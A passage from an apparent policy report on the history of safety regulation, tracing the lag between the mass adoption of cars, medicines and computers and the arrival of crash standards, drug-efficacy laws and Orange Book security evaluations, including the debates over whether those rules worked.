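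Car insurers also had less reason to test products than the fire insurers who had paid for electrical laboratories. A liability policy covers harm the driver does to other people, so the insurer usually paid nothing when a car's design injured its own driver. Its costs depended mainly on how often its customers caused crashes, which gave it more reason to study drivers than car design.

Consumer demand was weak too. In 1956 Ford advertised a safety package that included stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries, and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry took this as proof that safety did not sell. One year's sales are poor evidence for that, since buyers were also choosing between styles, engines and prices. They also had no independent test showing whether the Ford was safer, which is the problem Akerlof described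 with second-hand cars.

### Crash research and the three-point belt

*Safety in accidents*, a paper in the history journal *Technology and Culture*, traces Hugh DeHaven's crash research to a 1917 crash that nearly killed him while he was training as a pilot. He became convinced that better engineering would have prevented the worst of his injuries. At Cornell University, he founded the Crash Injury Research project in 1942 to study aircraft accidents, and its counterpart for cars, Automotive Crash Injury Research, in 1953.

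DeHaven also studied people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand great force if something spreads the force out and lengthens the stop. The average deceleration *a* of a body that stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* is

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

In a crash at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), a driver who stops over 60 centimetres, as the front of the car crumples and a belt stretches, decelerates at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity. In the same crash, a driver who flies forward and stops against a hard surface that gives way by only 5 centimetres decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity, and is far more likely to die.

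The Cornell researchers tested this idea on real accidents. Over ten years they collected cases from 28 states and compared injuries in cars with different features. They found that people were hurt most often by being thrown out of the car or by hitting the steering wheel, instrument panel or windshield. They estimated that preventing ejection could cut deaths in injury-producing accidents by about a quarter, saving some 5,500 lives a year. They also found that seat belts, safety door latches and padded instrument panels reduced injuries to varying degrees.

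The project showed that design affected survival, but it did not certify or reject cars. It counts as a first specialist body only on a generous reading, and it came 33 years after mass deployment. Carmakers used some of its findings before any law required them to, for example when they began fitting stronger door latches on 1956 models.

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, designed the most important device, the three-point belt, and Volvo put it in its cars in 1959. A lap belt holds only the hips, so the upper body can still swing forward into the steering wheel. The three-point belt also holds the chest. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* notes that Volvo let every other maker use the patent free, and attributes this to marketing rather than altruism.

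American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the same year. At first it supported other organisations' road safety programmes, mostly aimed at drivers. It turned to research on vehicles after William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of the federal safety agency, took over in 1969. In its first decade, the institute gave insurers little of the product testing that Merrill's laboratory had provided in the 1890s.

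### Nader and the Acts of 1966

The death rate had been falling, which reassured people, but it rose from about 5.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1960 to 5.5 in 1966, and annual deaths reached about 51,000. By the mid-1960s some states had begun to require seat belts in new cars. In 1964 Congress ordered safety features for cars that the federal government bought, and the next year a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on car safety.

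The lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Its first chapter argued that the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension made the car likely to go out of control. Other chapters dealt with the "second collision", in which a person strikes the inside of the car, and drew on the Cornell research. General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to follow Nader and question people who knew him. Its president apologised before the Senate in March 1966, and the scandal made the book famous.

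Congress passed two laws that summer without opposition, and President Johnson signed them on 9 September 1966. The Highway Safety Act covered drivers and roads, and made states set up safety programmes or risk losing federal money. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to write standards for vehicles.

A federal review in 1972 found that the Corvair, Nader's best-known example, handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. But the evidence on second collisions did not depend on the Corvair, and Cornell had gathered much of it before Nader wrote. The scandal probably hastened and strengthened the law, but Congress was already interested because of rising deaths and the crash research.

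| Protective system | Milestone | Year | Years from Model T (1908) | Years from mass deployment (1920) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and roads | First driving licences | 1903 | −5 | −17 |
| Drivers and roads | Model traffic code | 1926 | 18 | 6 |
| Vehicle design | First specialist body: Cornell car project | 1953 | 45 | 33 |
| Vehicle design | Binding requirement: safety Act | 1966 | 58 | 46 |
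| Vehicle design | Common standard: most federal standards take effect | 1968 | 60 | 48 |

The lag between mass car ownership and safety rules was much shorter in Britain, where mass ownership came later. Britain required front seat belts in new cars by the late 1960s, about ten years after a quarter of its households had a car. British regulators could use American research and Swedish engineering that had not existed when American families bought their first Model Ts.

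In the United States, each carmaker certifies that its own cars comply with the standards, and no official has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as Congress renamed the agency in 1970, buys cars from dealers, tests them and can act against those that fail. European countries instead use type approval, which requires independent testing and an authority's approval before a model goes on sale.

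The first standards covered parts such as seat belts, windshields and steering columns. The agency soon tried to require cars to pass a whole-vehicle crash test with dummies in the seats. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent part of this plan back to the agency, because the Act required objective standards and the agency had described the dummy so loosely that two laboratories could have got different results from the same car. In 1973 the agency published a detailed specification for a dummy.

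In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that such court cases pushed the agency away from ambitious standards and towards recalls. Recalls were easier to defend in court, but they did less for safety because defects cause only a small share of deaths. Leverett and colleagues, who cite the book, see the change more as a practical lesson, in which the government learned that crash tests alone were not enough and that it also had to force unsafe cars off the road. These explanations can both be true, since a car whose design passes every test can still leave the factory with a faulty part.

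### How a crash test became a rating

A pass-or-fail safety standard doesn't help buyers choose between two cars that both pass, and it gives a maker no credit for exceeding the minimum. In 1972 Congress told the government to develop crash information for consumers, and in 1979 NHTSA began publishing crash-test results under its New Car Assessment Program.

The agency crashed each car head-on into a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour. The compulsory test used 30, and the extra five miles an hour raised the energy of the crash by 36 percent, enough to separate good cars from merely adequate ones. Sensors in the dummies measured forces on the head, chest and thighs. Engineers turned the head measurement into a single number, the head injury criterion (HIC):

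HIC = max { (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [average of *a* between *t*₁ and *t*₂]^2.5 }

Here *a* is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are times in seconds, and the score is the highest value that any interval gives. The traditional limit is 1,000. Raising the acceleration to the power 2.5 makes a short, violent stop score much worse than a long, gentle one. A head that stops evenly from 30 miles an hour in a hundredth of a second scores about 2,200. If padding or an air bag stretches the stop to two hundredths of a second, the score falls to about 770.

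Few car buyers could interpret a dummy reading such as a head injury criterion (HIC) of 770, so from the 1994 model year NHTSA converted the readings into an estimated chance of serious injury and then into stars. Five stars for a frontal crash meant a chance of 10 percent or less, and one star meant 46 percent or more. Shoppers could then compare two cars of similar size at a glance. In 1995 the insurers' institute added its own ratings, from a test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. This concentrates the load on one side, so it can expose a weak passenger compartment that survives a full-width crash.

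In 1994 the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane checked whether the ratings predicted deaths on real roads by studying head-on collisions between cars with good scores and cars with poor ones. The belted driver of the car with the better score had, on average, a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of dying. The ratings covered one kind of crash, though, and a small car with five stars could still protect its occupants poorly in a collision with a much heavier one.

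Third Bit argues that buyers mostly look at price, fuel economy and styling and do not systematically look for crash ratings. That may be right, but ratings can still work if makers fear bad publicity. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, credits some lives saved to makers' voluntary improvements in response to the frontal tests. He found no such effect for pickup trucks and vans, and NHTSA had not evaluated its side-impact ratings.

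### Did the standards save lives?

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the most influential argument that the federal standards did not reduce deaths. He reasoned that people drive faster or less attentively in a safer car because an accident is less dangerous to them. The extra crashes then offset some of the gain in protection and harm pedestrians, who have no seat belts or padded dashboards. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the standards, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and compared its predictions with the actual rates after 1966. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* summarises the finding as no reduction in total deaths. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, put the behavioural claim more cautiously, as evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

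If safer designs cut the chance of dying in a given crash by 20 percent, drivers would have to crash 25 percent more often to cancel the benefit. Drivers might well take a little more risk in safer cars without crashing that much more often.

Critics attacked the statistics first. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to usefully predict deaths without regulation. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on overall death figures that did not separate deaths by the type of vehicle involved. Motorcyclist deaths, for example, depended on how many people rode and whether they wore helmets, and had little to do with padded dashboards. When Robertson accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, the same model indicated that regulation had reduced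 deaths and showed no effect on pedestrian deaths.

Later economists found that riskier driving offset at most part of the standards' safety gains. Crandall and Graham found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, 1984). Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, 1985). But Graham and Garber noted that many researchers still believed the standards had failed to save lives (*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, 1984).

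A stronger test compares individual vehicles instead of national totals. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and accounted for the type and age of the vehicle. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially lower occupant death rates per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. The study estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.

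The safety system for vehicle design was roughly mature around 1981, with federal standards in force, public crash ratings and this evidence of falling harm. That was 61 years after mass deployment.

Kahane's 2015 report covers a much longer period. By then NHTSA had published 82 evaluations, each comparing deaths in vehicles built just before and just after a technology was introduced. Kahane combined these results, starting with the deaths expected without the technologies. Of 1,000 drivers who would have died in frontal collisions with other vehicles in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would save 121, leaving 879. Three-point belts would cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510. Frontal air bags would cut deaths among these belted drivers by a further 25.3 percent, to about 381. By this calculation, for every 381 such deaths in cars with all three technologies,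 619 drivers are saved.

He applied this reasoning to each year's crash records and estimated that vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The number saved per year grew from 115 to 27,621. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

| Occupants of cars and light trucks | 1960 | 2012 |
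|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 28,183 | 21,696 |
| Vehicle miles (billions) | 662 | 2,653 |
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 4.26 | 0.82 |

The death rate fell by 81 percent, only partly because of vehicle technology. Kahane estimates that this technology made the average vehicle 56 percent less deadly, while everything else, including roads, medicine, drunk-driving laws and the ageing of the baby boomers, cut the risk by 57 percent. Together, these reductions left 19 percent of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19).

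Kahane's figure measures the effect of the technologies rather than of the law, so it includes belts bought before any standard required them and improvements that no standard ever required. Some makers would surely have fitted many of these devices anyway, though probably later and in fewer cars. NHTSA was also assessing its own programme. Even so, Kahane's estimates for the early years are lower than those of the 1981 study. His index of vehicle risk, set at 100 for 1955, was still above 90 in 1975 and at 87 in 1983, which implies only about 3,000 to 5,000 lives saved a year in that period. The 1981 figure works out at more than 9,000 a year.

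The slow start had two causes. Old cars stayed on the road for years after the standards took effect, and many people did not use the belts in the new ones. NHTSA required many 1974 models to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. *Highway madness!*, a thesis on post-war traffic safety politics, finds that working-class white men in particular saw compulsory safety as an attack on their freedom to judge risks for themselves. Between 1984 and 1988 states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and millions began to use belts that had been in their cars for years. Kahane's index fell steeply during those years, the only abrupt drop in the series.

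## Why were medicines sold for decades without proof that they worked?

No American law made companies prove that a new medicine worked until 1962, about 80 years after packaged remedies became a national business. Doctors knew for most of that time that many of these remedies were useless, but researchers had no reliable way to show whether a medicine worked until they began running randomised trials in the 1940s. Congress also delayed the two most important drug laws for a long time, and passed them only after disasters.

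### When the clock starts

People have always taken medicines, so there was no year in which a quarter of households first had one. The nearest substitute is the rise of "patent medicines", ready-made remedies that companies sold under brand names, usually with secret recipes and often without a patent. American factories made about $3.5 million worth in 1859 and about $75 million in 1904. The makers formed a national trade association in 1881, which is a reasonable starting date, though a date ten years earlier or later would be just as reasonable.

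*The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* (Swann 2005) describes makers who hid opiates, cocaine and alcohol in their products and pressured newspapers not to print critical articles. The drugs that doctors prescribed were unreliable too. Pharmacists who tested samples of the drug belladonna leaf found that three-quarters contained less than the standard amount of the active ingredient. That standard came from the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of drug identities and strengths that doctors first published in 1820. Only some states gave the book legal force before 1906.

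### The laws of 1902 and 1906

The first strict federal law on medicines covered only vaccines, serums and similar products, not ordinary drugs. In 1901, 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them with contaminated diphtheria antitoxin, a serum made from horse blood. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required makers of these products to hold a federal licence, accept inspections and print an expiry date on the label. American companies had begun selling diphtheria antitoxin in the 1890s, less than ten years before the law.

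In the same year, Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, announced a Drug Laboratory for ordinary drugs. Its director, Lyman Kebler, came from the drug company Smith Kline and French and at first worked alone. One of his main tasks was to find out whether chemists could agree on what a drug contained. When a group of chemists tested similar samples of aconite, a poisonous plant drug, using the Pharmacopeia's method, their results varied by 51 percent from the average. Another method cut the variation to 10 percent.

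The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 followed magazine exposés of patent medicines and banned adulterated or misbranded drugs from interstate trade. Labels had to disclose ingredients such as alcohol and opiates, and many makers dropped narcotics rather than list them, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Companies did not have to send the government any information before selling a drug, and they could sell one weaker than the Pharmacopeia's standard if the label said so.

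The law was even weaker against false cures. In 1910 the government seized a worthless cancer remedy, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could do. Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment of 1912, which banned false claims meant to defraud. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the seller knew the product was useless. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The jury found for him even though the government presented death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract.

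### The doctors' private checker

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main body for American doctors, set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Morris Fishbein, the long-time editor of the association's journal, wrote that the Council's first job was to advise the journal's editor on which medicines companies could advertise in it. The association then opened a laboratory to check what products contained, and published a yearly book of accepted drugs called *New and Nonofficial Remedies*.

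The Council had power because it controlled companies' access to doctors through the journal. To reach them there, a company had to submit evidence for its claims and keep its labels and advertising within the Council's rules. Stormont, the Council's secretary and a former medical director of the FDA, explained in the 1953 article *New and Nonofficial Remedies* that the average doctor had neither the time nor the facilities to evaluate new drugs.

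The Council was a specialist body with a written standard, but for half a century it applied that standard only to companies that sought its approval. Stormont admitted that some useful drugs were missing from the book because their makers had never submitted them. Patent-medicine companies that advertised to the public could ignore the Council altogether. The association also had a financial conflict, because it earned advertising revenue from companies whose products carried its Seal of Acceptance, as CSTS's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* points out. It ended the seal in 1955, when the FDA was already reviewing new drugs for safety, and abolished the Council's successor in 1972.

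### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical then used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It sent out 633 shipments of the mixture under the name "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

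The American Medical Association (AMA), a private body, found the poison before the FDA did. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the AMA on 11 October 1937, and its laboratory identified the diethylene glycol and issued warnings. The FDA heard three days later and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. They and other officials got back all but about six gallons of the 240 the company had made. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

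The law allowed companies to sell an untested poison as medicine. The FDA could seize Massengill's product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938. It required companies to test new drugs for safety and submit the results before sale, and it authorised factory inspections. But if the FDA did not object within a set period, the company could start selling the drug. The Act did not require proof that a drug worked, and companies did not have to tell the FDA when they tested a drug on people.

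### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims. During the hearings, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, repeatedly told the company that its safety data were inadequate, which each time stopped the application from being approved automatically. In late 1961 doctors in Europe established that the drug caused severe birth defects, which had harmed thousands of babies there. Merrell had already given out more than two million tablets in the United States for "investigational" use, which the law hardly regulated.

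President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and the FDA had to approve each drug before it could be sold. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, and the FDA could stop or change a trial.

The new efficacy rule had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. The 1938 safety rule had already kept the drug off the American market, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this point and says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer today. The new controls on trials did address the danger directly, because American patients had received the tablets as an experiment.

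| Milestone in the United States | Year | Years from 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard for purity: Pharmacopeia | 1820 | −61 |
| First specialist body: Drug Laboratory | 1902 | 21 |
| Binding requirement: purity and honest labels | 1906 | 25 |
| Binding requirement: proof of safety | 1938 | 57 |
| Binding requirement: proof of efficacy | 1962 | 81 |
| Common standard for trials: FDA rules | 1970 | 89 |

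The lag is much shorter if it is measured from the arrival of powerful modern antibacterials. The first of them, sulfanilamide, reached American patients around 1936, about two years before the safety law.

Britain and West Germany began requiring proof that medicines worked later than the United States did. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and drug companies voluntarily agreed not to sell products without its approval. In July 1968 an MP cited the American efficacy review and asked whether Britain's checks were good enough. The health minister replied that he had full confidence in the Committee (Hansard, 1968). Parliament passed the Medicines Act that October, and compulsory licensing, which covered safety, quality and efficacy, began in 1971. West Germany's first general medicines law, in 1961, required companies to register drugs but not to prove that they worked.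 A 1976 law added that requirement and took effect in 1978. Measured from 1881 to the laws of 1968 and 1976, the lag is 87 years for Britain and 95 for West Germany. Both countries already had large medicine trades in 1881, so earlier starting dates might be more appropriate.

### Why proof of efficacy was hard to demand earlier

Most people recover from most illnesses, which makes useless medicines look effective. Suppose 80 percent of people with a sore throat get better within a week whatever they take. If 10,000 of them buy a worthless syrup, 8,000 will recover, and many will sincerely recommend it.

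A doctor who compares treated and untreated patients can also reach the wrong conclusion. If she gives a new drug only to patients who seem strong enough to tolerate it, they will do better than the others even if the drug does nothing. Random allocation solves this because neither the doctor's judgement nor the patient's condition affects who gets the drug. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, strength and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

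In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published the trial that made the method famous, a test of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the patients given streptomycin (7 percent) and 14 of the others (27 percent) had died. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials.

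If 1948 is the starting point, the efficacy law came 14 years later, a short lag compared with the 81 years in the table. According to the FDA, Robert Temple, a senior official there, recalled that most people did not know how to run controlled trials when the law first required them. The agency learned by examining the flaws in the trials that companies sent in, and in 1970 it published rules on what counted as a well-controlled study. Congress therefore needed a method that some experts could use, but it did not need to wait until the whole industry could use it. AI auditing has not reached that point at its most demanding levels, since Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge the top two of their four levels of assurance not yet feasible.

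Proof of safety was not required until 1938, and politics and the industry's resistance explain that delay better than the lack of a method does. Kebler's colleagues were testing drugs on animals by 1908. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger of the elixir, and that medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

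The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them and told companies, in a Federal Register notice (1966), to submit their evidence. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists, in thirty panels, judged every claim for every drug separately. They used the companies' evidence, the FDA's files, and the medical literature.

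The panels covered more than 3,000 products and 16,000 claims, and finished in 1969. Turning their judgements into decisions took much longer. By 1984, the FDA's figures for 3,443 products were:

| Result | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Pending | 167 | 5% |

The FDA counts a drug as effective if it works for at least one use on its label, so the 65 percent includes drugs with some unsupported claims. "Not effective" means the company lacked substantial evidence, and some of those drugs may have helped some patients. Even so, nearly a third of the medicines that had passed a safety review could not meet the new standard.

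Panalba, a popular mixture of two antibiotics, was an early test of the FDA's power to act on the results. The FDA moved to take it off the market, and its maker, Upjohn, sued, as Mintz (1969) reported in *Science*. Upjohn argued that doctors' long and wide use of the drug was evidence that it worked. In 1970 an appeals court ruled that commercial success was not substantial evidence.

Some cases lasted far longer, because a drug can stay on sale until its case closes. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on a group of hormone combinations, 64 years after the 1962 law. Several proceedings are still open, including one on Donnatal, a mixture of a sedative and drugs that relax the gut.

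### Trials for hire

The 1962 law made trials a condition of sale, so drug companies needed doctors to recruit patients, monitors to check records and statisticians to analyse results. A company might need hundreds of these people for one large trial and few afterwards, so it made sense to hire them through outside firms, which are called contract research organisations.

Dennis Gillings, a British statistician at the University of North Carolina, analysed data for drug companies before founding Quintiles in 1982. Other large contract research firms started in the same decade. Quintiles later merged with a health-data company to become IQVIA, which had revenue of about $15 billion in 2023, part of it from selling data. The industry grew partly because the law required trials, which gave drug companies much more work to outsource. It also grew because trials became larger and many new biotechnology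 companies had no research staff of their own.

Drug companies pay the contract research firms that collect their evidence, so the "auditee pays" conflict of interest applies to these firms too, and the FDA still has to decide whether to believe the evidence. In 1976 FDA investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the largest American firms testing chemicals and drugs on animals, had fabricated results. The FDA issued rules on laboratory practice in 1978 so that inspectors could check how a laboratory had produced its data. Courts convicted three Industrial Bio-Test managers in 1983.

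### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

At Kefauver's hearings, a former medical director of a drug company complained that firms "market so many of their failures". The efficacy rule was meant to stop this, but Sam Peltzman argued that it did more harm than good.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

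new drugs = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *X* measures recent prescription sales, *P* measures recent spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced. He assumed that companies want more drugs on sale when the market grows, and that each year they fill part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. His estimate of *k* was 0.67, so they filled about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, which was 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the entire difference to the law.

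Fewer drugs could still be better for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. He found that sales fell very little, and concluded that the benefits of the missing drugs greatly exceeded the waste avoided. He estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

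His result depends on doctors learning from experience which drugs work. They often cannot, which is why controlled trials exist. Doctors kept prescribing Panalba for years, for example. A drug may sell steadily because it works, or only because its users cannot tell that it doesn't.

Peltzman's main analysis also left out combinations of existing drugs and duplicates sold under new brand names. Combinations made up about 80 percent of this group, whose introductions fell from about 298 a year to 94. He acknowledged in a footnote that leaving them out might matter, because the AMA's experts were especially critical of combinations. Even among single-ingredient drugs that the AMA had evaluated, he classed 8 of the 80 from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. He judged that the money wasted was small either way.

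Another difficulty is that introductions of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. Peltzman's equation accounts for that fall, but it estimates four numbers from only 15 years of data. Thalidomide might also have made companies more cautious without any new law. Still, Peltzman's best evidence that American rules mattered is a comparison with Britain, which had its own thalidomide victims. The United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71.

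Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also concluded that regulation was a major factor in making drug research costlier and riskier, and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. According to a 1977 Cato Institute essay, policymakers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". The law very probably reduced the number of new drugs. It is much less certain that patients were worse off as a result, and Peltzman's calculation left out safety, so it does not count any harm that the new controls on trials prevented by stopping dangerous drugs.

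### Disaster or preparation?

In the usual account of these laws, a disaster arouses the public, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines this account for the 1938 Act. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter puts more weight on officials, who have to define what a disaster means before it can change the law.

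The events of 1937 fit his view. A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, recounts that FDA officials had assembled an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, known as the "Chamber of Horrors", and that women's organisations campaigned for the bill. When the elixir killed people, the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, publicly blamed the weak law and linked the deaths to earlier ones from other drugs.

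Still, the deaths changed the content of the law as well as its timing. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the changes the agency had already sought under Roosevelt included food standards, a ban on false therapeutic claims and control of advertising. The law's most important provision required proof that new drugs were safe before they were sold, and Ballentine writes that Congress added it to prevent another such tragedy.

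Preparation mattered more in 1962. Kefauver's 1961 bill already contained an efficacy requirement, and Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, shows that the agency's reviewers were weighing efficacy in the 1950s, before the law required it. "The Conquering Bureaucracy", a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, interprets it as an account of officials who used such opportunities to expand their own influence. The officials could have done so and still been right about the drugs.

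Neither a conspicuous disaster nor a pending bill was enough alone to change the law. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, was killing and blinding Americans from about 1934, but a reform bill already before Congress still stalled. The drug's victims were harmed one at a time over several years, whereas the elixir killed 105 people within weeks and everyone could trace the deaths to one product from one company. West Germany had far more thalidomide victims than the United States but no efficacy bill before its parliament, and it took 14 years longer to require proof that medicines worked.

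## How did computer security become a large industry, and did it become a reliable one?

The US government began testing the security of commercial computers in the early 1980s, about 15 years before a quarter of American homes were online. Few businesses wanted the most secure products that passed its tests. The industry that grew sold virus scanners, firewalls and later audits instead, and the world now spends more than $200 billion a year on security. Researchers still have little evidence that the audits and certificates prevent break-ins.

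### When the internet reached a quarter of homes

The Census Bureau first asked about internet use in 1997. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger 2001) reports that somebody used the internet at home in 18.0 percent of households in 1997, 26.2 percent in 1998 and 41.5 percent in August 2000. Mass deployment therefore dates from 1998. The 1997 survey counted only people who went online through a computer, but few had any other way to go online.

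The lag could also be measured from an earlier date. Home computers, most of them not connected to a network, reached a quarter of households in about 1994. Banks, universities and armed forces relied on shared machines long before that, and the armed forces were the first to ask for protection.

### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s many people could use one mainframe at the same time, and the US armed forces wanted to let people without security clearance share machines that held secrets. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, flew mostly unclassified missions but sometimes had to keep one secret. A Defense Department task force concluded that existing technology could not make such sharing safe, according to Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner, whose account is unflattering, worked on the problem in the 1970s, reviewed drafts of the standard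 that followed and later led Microsoft's secure-development team.

The department first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it switched to testing products that computer companies already sold, and in 1981 it set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. In August 1983 the centre published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

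The book sorted systems into seven classes. The descriptions below simplify the definitions in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), and the counts come from Lipner.

| Class | What a system needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to reach a higher class | not counted |
| C1 | Users can stop others reading their files | 1 |
| C2 | Logins and records that trace actions to individuals | 32 |
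| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, with rules users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy for the whole system, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

The important step was from C2 to B1. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. If the owner runs a malicious program, the program can copy the file to a place where a spy can read it. A B1 system blocks the copy, because no program handling secret data may write to a file that people with a lower clearance can read.

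A company submitted its product to a team of evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres, who studied its documents and design and decided whether it met the requirements of the class. The results surprised some companies. IBM expected its RACF security product to reach C2, but it got only C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that clearing this data would slow the machine too much. A competitor's product cleared it and got C2.

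Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. They argued on an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower security classes, so companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers never used. According to *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, an evaluation could take two or three years, and by then the product was usually out of date.

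Commercial buyers had little use for the higher classes. A bank worries more about somebody altering its accounts than about a clerk with "secret" clearance reading a "top secret" file. The National Research Council noted that the book paid too little attention to data integrity and contained little about networks. Schaefer, who helped write the classes, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that they addressed standalone computers. Even military users struggled with the labelling rules. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on a message system, it found the result almost unusable.

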